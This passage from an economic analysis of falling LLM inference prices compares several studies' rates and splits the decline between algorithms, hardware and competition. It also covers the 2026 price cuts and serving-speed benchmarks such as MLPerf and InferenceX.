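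Du's rates are also low, but they do not measure the price of a fixed ability. Du sorted models into tiers and fitted a curve to the input prices in each. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier, 1.55 years in the middle tier and 3.59 years among flagships. The tiers depend partly on price, so when a capable model becomes cheap enough, it can count as an economy model instead of lowering the price of the middle tier. The curves also fit badly, with time explaining 31% of the variation in the middle tier and only 3% among flagships.

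| Source | What gets cheaper | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | One question at a fixed score, 2023–2026 | 13× |
| Cottier and colleagues | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score, to early 2025 | 9× to 900× |
| *Cost-of-Pass* | One correct answer in mathematics | 3.2× and 24.5× |
| WeirdML data | One coding task at a fixed score, 2023–2025 | about 64× |
| MIRI | Running the Intelligence Index tests | about 73× |
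| CatalystNeuro | One task at a fixed index score, year to August 2026 | about 30× |
| Zhu | Tokens at a fixed ability, across all models, 2025–2026 | 1.7× |
| Du | Tokens within a tier, ability not fixed, 2020–2026 | 1.2× to 1.9× |

Roodman's 13× is the best single figure for a buyer who can switch freely to the cheapest adequate model. It covers several kinds of task over about three years and accounts for the number of tokens each answer needs. Buyers who stay with one model get almost none of this fall. Zhu found that the posted prices of individual models fell only 7% a year.

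### Why Zhu's rate is so much lower

Averaging over all models on sale, including many that are poor value, accounts for part of the gap between 1.7× and 13×, but it can't be the main reason. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, as Roodman does, and found that the price fell 1.6× a year for the median ability of January 2025 and 2.3× a year for the 75th percentile.

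The definition of ability probably matters more. A small model that is unusually good at mathematics can set a record on a mathematics benchmark, but not on a scale that combines dozens of benchmarks. Zhu also measures the price per token, which leaves out savings from models that need fewer tokens for the same answer. The median ability of early 2025 was hardly new by then, so Roodman's results on older scores would suggest a slow fall, although 1.6× is still well below 4.7×.

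The estimated fall in price also depends heavily on which models are counted. For 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Zhu found that the price of a given ability fell about 7× during 2025. Weighting each model by the tokens it processed raised this to about 22×, so the price fell faster among the most heavily used models. These estimates cover only one year and one marketplace, and their intervals are wide.

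Zhu's index also fell in jumps. Half the total fall came in two months of 2025, when strong, cheap models entered the data: DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February, and two small versions of GPT-5 in September. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu warns that a rate fitted to such a short and uneven period cannot support a forecast.

### Tokens or tasks

Before reasoning models became common, it made little difference whether a study measured the price per token or per answer. A 2025 check by Epoch AI, quoted on the blog Simian Words, found that the cost of running an evaluation had fallen about as fast as the price per token.

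With reasoning models, the cost of a task can fall faster or slower than the price per token. In the FrontierMath example from earlier, the newer model used nearly nine times fewer tokens but cost only a third as much, because each token was more expensive. From evidence of this kind, Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given ability falls by very roughly 5× to 10× a year, somewhat below Roodman's average.

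Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts all came from July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set records in Roodman's data in the months compared. The result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the 13× figure.

Even a fall in the cost per question may overstate the saving on real work. A company that uses a model for open-ended tasks also pays for failed attempts and for people to check the results, and those costs may not fall as fast.

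### Short periods and few models

Annual rates extrapolated from a few months of data can be implausible. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, compared Luna with GPT-5.4, a flagship from March 2026 with the same Intelligence Index score. After the July price cut, Luna's tokens cost about a thirteenth as much, a fall over four months that is equivalent to about 2,000× a year. At Luna's launch price three weeks earlier, the fall would have been 2.5×, or about 16× a year.

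The 900× in Cottier and colleagues' range has the same weakness. This trend, for GPT-4o's score on GPQA, is based on four models over seven months, priced at $7.50, $6.00, $2.19 and $0.12 per million tokens. Without the last model, Microsoft's Phi 4, the fitted rate drops from about 900× to 31× a year. The 9× at the other end of the range is better supported. One of the trends with that rate, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, is based on six models over 19 months.

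Even with longer data series, the estimated rate depends on how the regression treats error. In the WeirdML data, the price falls 33× a year if all the error is assigned to the price, and about 145× a year if it is all assigned to the date. The 64× estimate is a compromise between the two.

### Difficulty, contamination and distilled models

Prices for harder tasks have not consistently fallen faster or slower than prices for easier ones. In Cottier and colleagues' data, the price of reaching higher scores mostly fell faster, but Erol and colleagues found a much slower fall on AIME than on the easier MATH-500. AIME problems need long chains of reasoning, so perhaps small models could not yet replace large ones there. Very low scores are a poor basis for measuring price declines because a weak model can reach them partly by luck. GPQA questions have four options, so GPT-4's 33% is only eight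 points better than guessing.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. It can make a small, cheap model appear to match an expensive one. Zhu checked for signs of it in the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on the ability scale. The check could cover nine of them, and six of those behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with contamination but does not prove it.

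Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it lowered the measured fall in price from 2.4× to 1.5× a year when Zhu took the ability estimates at face value. With the method chosen in advance, which allows for error in the estimates, the rate went from 1.7× to 1.4×, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Two benchmarks can rank models the same way and still give different rates, because the rate depends on how much better one model is than another.

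Distilled models can have a similar effect without having seen any test questions. Models distilled from R1, for example, came much closer to R1's score on MATH than on GPQA. In Cottier and colleagues' data, nine of the 21 price trends end with Phi 4, a small model trained largely on machine-written text. None of those nine measures ability by Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The price of matching GPT-4o fell about 900× a year when ability was measured by GPQA and about 170× a year when it was measured by the Arena. The Arena trend runs two months longer and includes different models, so test scores that overstate ability explain at most part of that difference.

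## How much of the fall is due to algorithms and how much to hardware?

*The Price of Progress*, the main attempt to separate the causes of falling prices, estimates that algorithms make a given ability about 3× cheaper each year. Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast prices fell, used open-weight models to remove the effect of competition, and then divided out hardware progress. They found that algorithms contributed much more than hardware, but the 3× estimate depends on which models are in the sample and assumes that hosts' margins stayed constant. The evidence better supports a range of roughly 2× to 4× a year.

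### From prices to a rate

For each model, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest token prices that any host charged, so a model that writes very long answers counts as expensive even if its tokens are cheap. The token counts came from Epoch AI, and the prices came from archived Artificial Analysis pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They added a new price point whenever a model's price changed, so the 138 price points for GPQA Diamond come from 93 models.

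They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + a × logit(score) + b × years

Here b is the yearly change in the log of the cost at a constant score, and the annual reduction factor is e^(−b). The logit of a score is log(score ÷ (1 − score)). It gives more weight to each point near the top of the scale, where points are harder to gain, so going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 68%.

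The main results cover only models on the price-performance frontier. Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that cost more and scored lower on a benchmark than an earlier model, because a buyer who cared about that benchmark would have no reason to choose it. About 40% of the GPQA price points remained.

### The split

| Annual reduction factor | GPQA, frontier only | GPQA, every model | AIME, frontier only | AIME, every model |
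|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 3.8× | 11.7× | 7.0× |
| Open-weight models | 4.6× | 1.2× | 4.7× | 2.7× |
| First row ÷ second row | 1.15× | 3.1× | 2.5× | 2.6× |
| Open-weight, after the paper's hardware adjustment | 3.2× | 0.85× | 3.3× | 1.9× |
| Open-weight, divided by 1.3 instead | 3.5× | 0.93× | 3.6× | 2.0× |

On the GPQA frontier, the price of a given score fell 5.3× a year among all models and 4.6× a year among open-weight ones (90% interval 2.2× to 9.6×). Gundlach and colleagues assume that open-weight prices fall only when costs do, so they attribute the remaining factor of 1.15 to competition cutting margins on closed models. Removing hardware progress from the 4.6× leaves 3.2× a year for algorithms.

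On mock problems for the AIME mathematics exam, prices across all models fell 11.7× a year, much faster than on GPQA, but open-weight prices fell at almost the same rate on both tests. That implies a factor of 2.5 from competition and 3.3 from algorithms. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Epoch AI had tested too few open-weight models to separate the two. Prices across all models fell 4.7× a year, but with only 13 price points the interval runs from 0.7× to 32×, which is compatible with no progress.

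Gundlach and colleagues make a mistake in their hardware adjustment. They multiply by 0.70 because they take hardware costs to fall 30% a year, citing Rahman. But Rahman's figure is a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar, which lowers the cost of the same work by only 23%. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives 3.5× on GPQA and 3.6× on AIME, as in the last row. The mistake matters little because multiplying by 0.70 is the same as dividing by 1.43, which is close to the 1.49× that Epoch AI now estimates for hardware.

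With the corrected figures, algorithms account for about 76% of the fall on GPQA, measured in logarithms, hardware for 16% and competition for 9%. On AIME, algorithms account for 52%, hardware for 11% and competition for 37%. The algorithmic rate is nearly the same on both tests, so the shares differ because of the part assigned to competition.

That part is very uncertain. If the two GPQA fits were independent, the 90% range for their ratio would run from about 0.4 to 3.4, and the range for AIME from about 0.8 to 8. They aren't independent, because both samples include the open-weight models, but the ranges give an idea of how little we can conclude from the ratio. The paper also describes the ratio as closed-weight progress divided by open-weight progress, but its tables compare open-weight models with all models, which would make any difference between open and closed models look smaller.

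Even a precise ratio would not isolate the effect of competition. Companies with closed models can distil from large unreleased models and use unpublished serving software, so their costs may fall faster than those of companies hosting open models. If the whole gap on AIME were technical, algorithms would have made frontier models 9× cheaper a year (11.7 ÷ 1.3). Gundlach and colleagues do have one piece of evidence for competition, which is that the lowest price among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA dropped suddenly, while open-weight prices did not.

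### Which models belong in the sample

The result depends heavily on which models are included, even though the GPQA and AIME estimates agree. With every open-weight model included, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2× a year (90% interval 0.6× to 2.4×). The paper's hardware adjustment lowers this to 0.85×, which would mean that algorithms got worse, making a given score 18% more expensive each year. On AIME, including every open-weight model lowers the algorithmic rate from 3.3× to 1.9× a year.

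Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers build many models for speed or for abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure, so an average over all models understates progress. This is reasonable, since a model tuned for conversation in French may be poor value on graduate-level physics without being a technical failure. But in the forum post where they first presented the work, they saw the same slow trend across all models and wrote, "We do not quite know why this is the case".

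Restricting the sample to the frontier can also exaggerate progress. A poor-value model from early in the period may stay in the sample because there were few earlier models to compare it with, while an equally poor one from late 2025 drops out. The frontier would also advance even if the typical model never got cheaper. If prices at a given score always varied tenfold around the same average, the cheapest model so far would keep getting cheaper simply because companies released more models.

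Some of that is real progress, since somebody has found a design that provides the same ability for less, but some may be luck or training aimed at the benchmark. The frontier is the right sample for a buyer who can pick the cheapest adequate model. As an estimate of how fast the field's methods improve, 3.5× is probably a little high, though the unrestricted 0.93× is hard to believe given the savings developers have measured directly.

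### Do open-weight prices follow costs?

The open-weight control only requires hosts' margins to stay constant, even if they sell above cost, because a constant margin doesn't affect the price trend. Erdil found that hosts of two Llama models charged less than twice their chip rent, which is reassuring about the level of margins but doesn't show how they changed.

A moderate change in hosts' margins would matter. If the typical host's margin had shrunk from 50% to zero over the study's 19 months, prices would have halved with no fall in costs. That price fall of 1.55× a year would reduce the algorithmic rate on GPQA from 3.5× to 2.3×. Hosts selling below cost to attract customers would have the same effect.

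More customers can also lower the price without better algorithms or chips, because their requests fill the batches, as in Patil's measurements. Gundlach and colleagues believe that large providers' economies of scale hardly affect their results for open-weight hosts, but they offer no measurement of this. The three-way split doesn't separate out this effect, so any fall in price it caused counts as algorithmic progress.

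Differences in speed also complicate price comparisons. A reader of the forum post questioned whether the lowest price equals the cost of serving. The authors agreed that many hosts probably set prices for fast service, but hoped that the cheapest hosts at different times would at least have made similar choices about speed.

### What do hosts pay for their chips?

Rahman's 1.3× comes from the release prices of leading chips, but a host's costs depend on what it pays per hour for the chips it uses, which can be several years old. The table shows how much of the 4.6× fall in open-weight GPQA prices algorithms would account for under different assumptions.

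| Assumption about hardware | Hardware factor per year | Left for algorithms | Hardware's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chips at a constant rent | 1.0× | 4.6× | 0% |
| Rahman's estimate | 1.3× | 3.5× | 17% |
| The paper's adjustment | 1.43× | 3.2× | 23% |
| Epoch AI's newer estimate | 1.49× | 3.1× | 26% |
| Computing per dollar doubles each year | 2.0× | 2.3× | 45% |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. Computing power per dollar, averaged over all AI chips sold, roughly doubled each year from mid-2024 as buyers moved to Blackwell chips, and most of the study's price data come from after then. But companies keep chips for years, so the average chip in use must have improved more slowly than the average new purchase.

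The first row fits a company that kept renting the same H100s at the same price. The true figure was probably between the extremes and would differ from host to host. Hardware accounts for less than half of the fall in every row, so the conclusion that algorithms mattered more is safer than any particular rate.

### Using today's prices for old models

The 2025 forum post didn't need to adjust for hardware because Gundlach and colleagues compared old and new models at nearly the same date. They collected what hosts charged in May 2025, and used July prices for the newest models. An open-weight model from 2023 and one from 2025 were therefore running on the same generation of chips, so better hardware can't explain a difference in their prices.

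They tried two methods, both using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. In the first, they sorted open-weight models into bands by score and tracked the lowest price to date in each band. These prices fell 7× to 28× a year, with a geometric mean of about 12×. In the second, they fitted an equation like the one above to all models that scored between 40 and 70, and found that prices fell 3× a year for output tokens and 4× a year for a blend of three input tokens to one output token. The first method shows a faster fall largely because, again, it includes only the cheapest models.

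This design holds most serving software constant, as well as the chips. A host that runs a 2023 model in 2025 uses 2025 scheduling and kernels (the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chip), so the old model's price already reflects those improvements. The estimate therefore mainly captures changes in the models themselves, such as fewer active parameters or a smaller KV cache. Because it is based on price per token, it doesn't account for longer answers.

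The forum post's 3× to 4× is close to the later study's 3.5×, but the two rates measure different things. The later study includes gains from better serving software, which speed up the fall, and counts every token a model writes, which slows the fall when newer models reason at length. The two rates may be close only because these effects roughly cancel out.

Current prices of old models can also mislead. While collecting prices for the later paper, Gundlach and colleagues noticed that some open-weight models had become more expensive, usually because cheap hosts had stopped offering them. They excluded these increases from that paper's analysis. In the forum data, an old model still offered only by expensive hosts would have an inflated price, which would make newer models seem to have improved more than they had. Owners of closed models tended to leave old prices unchanged, so a closed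 model's 2025 price could reflect the hardware of its launch year.

### The price cuts of 2026

Through 2024 and 2025, companies rarely changed the price of a closed model after launch. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change in their data. In Zhu's data, too, prices fell mostly when new models came out, and these could differ from their predecessors in size, serving software and margin.

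In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of models it had only just launched. Those cuts are more informative, because buyers got the same model before and after. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, compiled a timeline of price changes at the two companies, including these:

| Date in 2026 | Change in price per million input and output tokens | Same model? |
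|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna goes from $1 and $6 to $0.20 and $1.20 | Yes |
| 21 August | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol goes from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20, for three months | Yes |
| 22 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol launches at $2 and $10 | No |
| 22 September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 launches at $4 and $20, against $5 and $25 for Opus 5 | No |

OpenAI presented the Luna cut as the result of greater efficiency. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), published the day before, describes how the company's engineers used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite its kernels, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on the small draft model used for speculative decoding, which made token generation over 15% more efficient.

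Together, those two gains would cut the cost of serving by a factor of about 1.44 (1.15 ÷ 0.8), while Luna's price fell by a factor of 5. On a logarithmic scale, the gains account for 23% of the price cut. If they were the only savings, and the new price covers the cost of serving, OpenAI's margin on Luna must have been at least 71% before the cut.

OpenAI's engineers also say that better load balancing, which spreads requests more evenly over the chips, "dramatically reduced" costs, but they give no figure. OpenAI also says the lower prices reflect years of improvements, but the launch price three weeks earlier could already have reflected much of that. Speculative decoding made Sol itself cheaper to run, but OpenAI did not change Sol's price that day. OpenAI therefore cut the price of another model far more than its published savings would justify.

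The timing of OpenAI's price cuts suggests that they were a response to competition. On 11 June, before OpenAI had announced GPT-5.6, The News International's *OpenAI may cut prices before Anthropic does, report says* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering steep cuts because it expected Anthropic to make some. A month later, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a 75% cut to counter the gains of Claude and of cheap Chinese models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that such cuts often come months after a launch. Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task.

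A company that cuts prices in response to competition may also have lower costs. Competition can determine when it passes on those savings, but its costs limit how far it can cut prices without losing money. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 takes less computing to serve than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this, but it launched the model on the same day as OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Sol. Outsiders can't tell how much of the price cut came from each cause.

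DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its open-weight model V4-Pro by 75% to attract developers, and later planned to charge different prices at peak and off-peak times, according to *AI大厂，打起了“Token奶茶大战”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. DeepSeek's improved drafting method produced about 50% more tokens per chip on its V4 models. Even if the company passed on that whole saving, it would explain only about 30% of the fourfold price cut, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest could come from other savings or a lower profit margin.

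This is the more serious problem for the method of *The Price of Progress*. If a price war lowers only closed models' prices, the ratio of the two trends rises and the method correctly attributes the difference to competition. If open-weight hosts cut their margins at the same time, the ratio hardly changes and the method counts the smaller margins as algorithmic progress. The published split ends in November 2025, so these cuts don't affect it, but anyone who extends it through 2026 will have to account for them.

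Du attributes 103.7% of the fall in cost to productivity and −0.9% to GPU hardware. The productivity figure is a residual, or what remains after subtracting the inputs Du could measure, so it includes shrinking margins as well as better algorithms. Du also argues that price falls changed from technology-driven to competition-driven in May 2024, and reports that OpenAI's market share dropped from 65% to 34%. If competition drove the fall after that date, much of the residual isn't productivity.

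The evidence for the date of the break is modest. Du tested every candidate month and kept the one with the strongest result, so the reported p-value of 0.005 overstates the evidence, and only 16 price observations come from before the break. But if Du is right, nearly all the data in *The Price of Progress* come from the competition-driven period, and its assumption of constant margins is harder to defend.

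### Prices that the studies don't see

List prices don't always match what buyers pay. Zhu notes that batch discounts, committed-use deals and enterprise agreements can lower the price, and that there is no public data on whether these discounts have grown. One model in Zhu's data had three prices at launch, depending on where a customer bought it.

The lack of data on stored prompts is a large gap. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the input and output prices of Fable 5 but cut the price of reading stored prompt text from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. A coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, and Woolf estimates that such reads make up 96% to 99% of token expenditure, so the cost of using the model fell by 70% to 75%. If those percentages refer to tokens and not dollars, the saving is smaller. It would be 44% with 97% stored tokens, 2% new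 input and 1% output.

Either way, a study based on input and output prices would show no change. Gundlach and colleagues left stored tokens out of their GPQA costs because they have little effect there. Stored tokens do matter for SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers had no historical prices for them, so they applied current ones to the whole period. Fable's cheaper reads may well have a technical cause, given how far DeepSeek has shrunk the KV cache, but Anthropic's costs aren't public.

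Average prices paid have the opposite weakness, because they can fall without any seller charging less. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, showing that the average cost per token had fallen by October 2026 to 43% of its April level. In Fortune (2026), the economist Kharazian attributes the decline in token prices both to price cuts by AI companies and to customers switching to cheaper, simpler models. The savings from switching come from neither algorithmic progress nor better hardware.

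### Savings that need both a new chip and new software

Some savings can't be divided cleanly between algorithms and hardware, even with perfect cost data. Shorter number formats are the clearest case, because faster 4-bit arithmetic needs both a chip with 4-bit circuits and a model that works well with 4-bit numbers.

The chips compared earlier provide an example. Per dollar of purchase price, Nvidia's GB300 does 1.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, and its 4-bit speed is 4.6 times the H100's 8-bit speed. The H100 has no faster 4-bit mode. For work limited by arithmetic, an operator who buys the new chip but keeps the 8-bit model gains a factor of 1.5. One who converts the model to 4 bits but keeps the old chip gains nothing. Doing both gains a factor of 4.6, and the split depends on the accounting rule:

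| How the rule treats number formats | Credited to hardware | Credited to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compares both chips at 8 bits | 1.5× | 3.1× |
| Multiplies speed by the number of bits, as Epoch AI does | 2.3× | 2.0× |
| Averages over both orders of adoption (the Shapley value) | 2.6× | 1.8× |
| Compares each chip in its fastest format | 4.6× | 1.0× |

Each of these rules is valid on its own, but combining two of them gives the wrong total. A forecaster who takes the hardware rate from the last row and the algorithmic rate from the first would count part of the saving twice, predicting a 14-fold saving (4.6 × 3.1) when the real one is 4.6-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' forum post counts shorter formats as algorithmic progress, while Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, would count the saving from them as hardware progress if it arrived with a new chip.

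Byrnes gives a similar example from training. A company runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed. It then buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers this to 40%. Its engineers get it back to 60%, which makes the system 1.5 times as efficient. But a forecaster who had already assumed that adding chips wouldn't lower efficiency shouldn't count this gain again.

Serving also takes continual software work to keep utilisation the same when a host moves to a faster chip. Dividing a price trend by the growth in maximum speed per dollar assumes that utilisation does stay the same. *The Price of Progress* counts this software work as hardware progress, because it allows the newer chip to deliver its advertised gain. If utilisation had dropped on newer chips, hosts would have saved less from hardware than the adjustment assumes, and algorithms would have accounted for more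 of the measured fall in price.

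## What do direct measurements of speed and energy show?

Prices alone don't show a host's margin, but a benchmark of serving speed can be used to estimate its costs. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) does this for the cloud company Crusoe, which sold DeepSeek-R1 at 36 tokens per second for each user. Crusoe charged $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens. Based on the paper's measurements, serving the model at about that speed on Nvidia's H200 chips costs at most $0.226 per million input tokens and $2.955 per million output tokens. Crusoe's margin would then be 83% on input and 45% on output, though the estimate leaves out the time chips sit idle.

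Measurements of speed, energy and model size exclude profit margins. They give rates of improvement from zero to more than 12× a year because each holds something different constant.

### Newer software on the same chip

The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf Inference, a set of tests in which companies serve the same models on their own systems and must reach a required accuracy. It publishes new results about every six months. In offline mode, the system gets all the requests at once. In server mode, requests arrive over time and the system must answer within time limits.

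NVIDIA compared the results of its GB300 racks in the September 2025 and April 2026 rounds. The hardware was the same, so the gains came from software.

| Model and mode | Tokens per second per chip, September 2025 | April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

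Much of the 2.77× gain came from server mode catching up with offline mode. In September, the racks ran DeepSeek-R1 half as fast in server mode as in offline mode, and by April they ran it 82% as fast. Narrowing that gap accounts for a factor of 1.65, and little of the gap is left. The remaining factor of 1.68 is the gain in offline speed, which came from faster and fewer kernels and from spreading requests more evenly over the chips. Only Nvidia's platform had entered DeepSeek-R1 in the September round, so there were no rival results to show how weak the starting point was.

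Small, familiar models gain much less. The cloud company Lambda ran Llama 3.1 8B on a server with eight B200s and beat the best results from six months earlier on identical hardware by at most 9%. HardverFokusz.hu reports that software made Nvidia's systems up to 1.6 times as fast between April and September 2026.

SemiAnalysis reruns its benchmark as new software comes out. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced the benchmark under that name in October 2025 and described hardware as improving in yearly jumps and software as improving every day. Gains over the first four months were less regular. Patel and colleagues found that the throughput of the B200 running SGLang, an open-source serving program, had doubled at some response speeds. The throughput of the older H200, running Nvidia's own serving software, had not changed because it had been close to the theoretical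 maximum from the start.

The largest gain on record is a 110-fold rise in throughput over 26 days, which SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* reports for AMD's MI355X chip running DeepSeek V4-Pro. Throughput started at only 20 tokens per second per chip, so the gain mostly reflects how slow the first version was.

These results suggest that software gains for each pairing of model and chip come early and then nearly stop. Compounding the 2.77× would give 7.7× a year, and compounding Lambda's 9% would give 1.2×, but neither rate is a sound basis for a forecast over several years. When a host moves to a new chip, the tuning starts again, so the useful comparison for long-run costs is between well-tuned software on the old chip and well-tuned software on the new one.

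A single technique can also produce a large one-time gain. DeepSeek-R1 has a built-in form of speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens ahead. In one of Patel and colleagues' comparisons, switching it on cut the cost from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, a factor of 4.4.

### Newer chips at the same response speed

Two chips can be compared fairly only at the same response speed. In one setup that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Two identical chips could therefore appear to differ 30-fold if one were measured at the slow setting and the other at the fast one.

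Even when chips are compared at the same speed, the result depends on which speed is chosen. Patel and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell racks produced 9.7 times as many DeepSeek-R1 tokens per dollar as Hopper chips at 40 tokens per second for each user, and up to 65 times as many at 116 tokens per second. Hosts selling the model on OpenRouter typically ran it at about 35 tokens per second, so the 9.7-fold gain was measured at a speed much closer to what customers were buying.

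About three years separate the H100 from the GB300, so the 9.7× gain works out to roughly 2.1× a year, well above the 1.3× to 1.5× a year estimated from specification sheets and chip prices. DeepSeek-R1 is a large mixture-of-experts model, a type that benefits more than most from racks of 72 linked chips. Shorter number formats also helped. In the most favourable comparisons, the GB300 produced 100 times as many tokens as the H100 when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit, and 65 times as many when both used 8-bit.

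The gains from the next generation, Vera Rubin, vary even more, from the near doubling in MLPerf Inference to Nvidia's claim of up to 30× per megawatt. MLPerf Endpoints, a newer MLCommons benchmark, replays the work of coding and office agents, whose median context grows from about 30,000 tokens to 200,000 over 300 responses. NVIDIA (2026) gives these results for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters:

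| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Requests served at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 56 | 50 |
| Total tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |

Vera Rubin produced 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 and 28 times as many per chip. Most of the difference comes from batch size, because the GB300s were serving only one request per chip and the newer chips were serving 32. MLCommons had not yet verified the Vera Rubin results. Nvidia's figure of up to 30 times more work per watt comes from its own tests on coding agents. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that the cost per token was also up to 35 times lower in those tests.

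The larger ratios apply only to long agent tasks with fast responses. A host that served the same agents more slowly could use bigger batches on its GB300s and would gain less from replacing them.

Specification sheets predict serving speed poorly, even between similar chips. On paper, the GB300 is 50% faster than the GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic and no faster in 8-bit. But Patel and colleagues measured DeepSeek-R1 running up to 50% faster on the GB300 in 8-bit and only 10% faster in 4-bit, perhaps because the software was new.

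The cloud company CoreWeave found the GB300 14% faster than the GB200 in MLPerf's server mode and 34% faster offline. SemiAnalysis puts the GB300's cost of ownership 20% higher, so on the server result it would deliver about 5% less performance per dollar. But on DeepSeek V4-Pro, the GB300 delivered up to 2.31 times as much performance per dollar because its extra memory allowed a better arrangement of the model across chips.

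Some comparisons don't separate gains from chips and gains from software. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that the best systems for Llama 2 70B became up to 50% faster in six months. This figure compares the fastest entry in each round, regardless of cost.

### Dividing one gain between chip and software

Cleanly separating hardware gains from software gains requires measuring the old and new chips, each with both the old and new software. SemiAnalysis comes close to this for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, at 30 to 90 tokens per second per user. The new software replaces 4-bit integers with Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format and uses new kernels for that format.

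- The B200 with the new format is 2.71 to 2.95 times as cheap per token as the H200 with the old one, or about 2.8 times.
- The B200 with the new format is 2.45 to 2.74 times as cheap as the same chip with the old one, or about 2.6 times.
- The B200 is therefore only about 1.1 times as cheap as the H200 when both use the old format (2.8 ÷ 2.6).

The missing measurement is the H200 with the new format. That chip has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, and the integers already save it the memory, so a gain of 1.0× is a reasonable assumption. The 2.8× then divides in these ways:

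| Order of the changes | Credited to the chip | Credited to software |
|---|---|---|
| New chip first, then new format | 1.1× | 2.6× |
| New format first, then new chip | 2.8× | 1.0× |
| Average of the two orders | 1.7× | 1.6× |

Software accounts for nearly all of the saving or none of it, depending on the order in which the changes are counted. Averaging over the orders divides the credit fairly, but the average doesn't match any choice a host can make. A host that already has B200s can get the 2.6× gain by switching to the new format, but one with H200s would have to buy new chips to gain anything from it.

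Software updates cause the same difficulty. A host that owned B200s in October 2025 could double its output at some speeds by February without new hardware. A host that kept its H200s until February and then replaced them would have attributed the whole improvement to the new chip. For this reason, The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* warns against comparing Nvidia's 2.7× gain from software with AMD's 3.1× gain from a new generation of chips.

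The 4-bit version may also perform slightly worse. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored very slightly higher in 8-bit than in 4-bit on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That test is so easy for current models that it might not reveal a larger loss on harder work.

### Energy per answer

Electricity is a small part of the cost of serving models, but a chip under steady load draws roughly constant power, so the energy used per answer is a rough measure of chip time. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured it for models small enough to run on a user's own machine, dividing the share of queries that a model answered successfully by the average power the chip drew. For chat, an answer was successful if an AI judge rated it at least as good as a much larger model's.

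For each year they paired a leading small model with a leading chip. The last column below follows from the two before it.

| Year | Model and chip | Success rate | Success rate per watt | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on Nvidia's Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple's M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

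Success per watt rose 5.3× over the two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute 3.1× of this to models and 1.7× to hardware. The 3.1× gain over two years is about 1.8× a year, so it does not support the estimate of 3× a year from prices. One figure caption in the paper gives the period as 16 months, which would make the gain from models 2.3× a year, but the main text and the yearly results both give two years.

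The 3.1× is the ratio of the two success rates, 71.3 ÷ 23.2, so it also doesn't measure the saving at a fixed level of ability. The ratio could not have exceeded 4.3, however much models improved, because no model can succeed more than 100% of the time. A user satisfied with Mixtral's success rate could have switched to a much smaller model by 2025, and the 3.1× doesn't include that saving.

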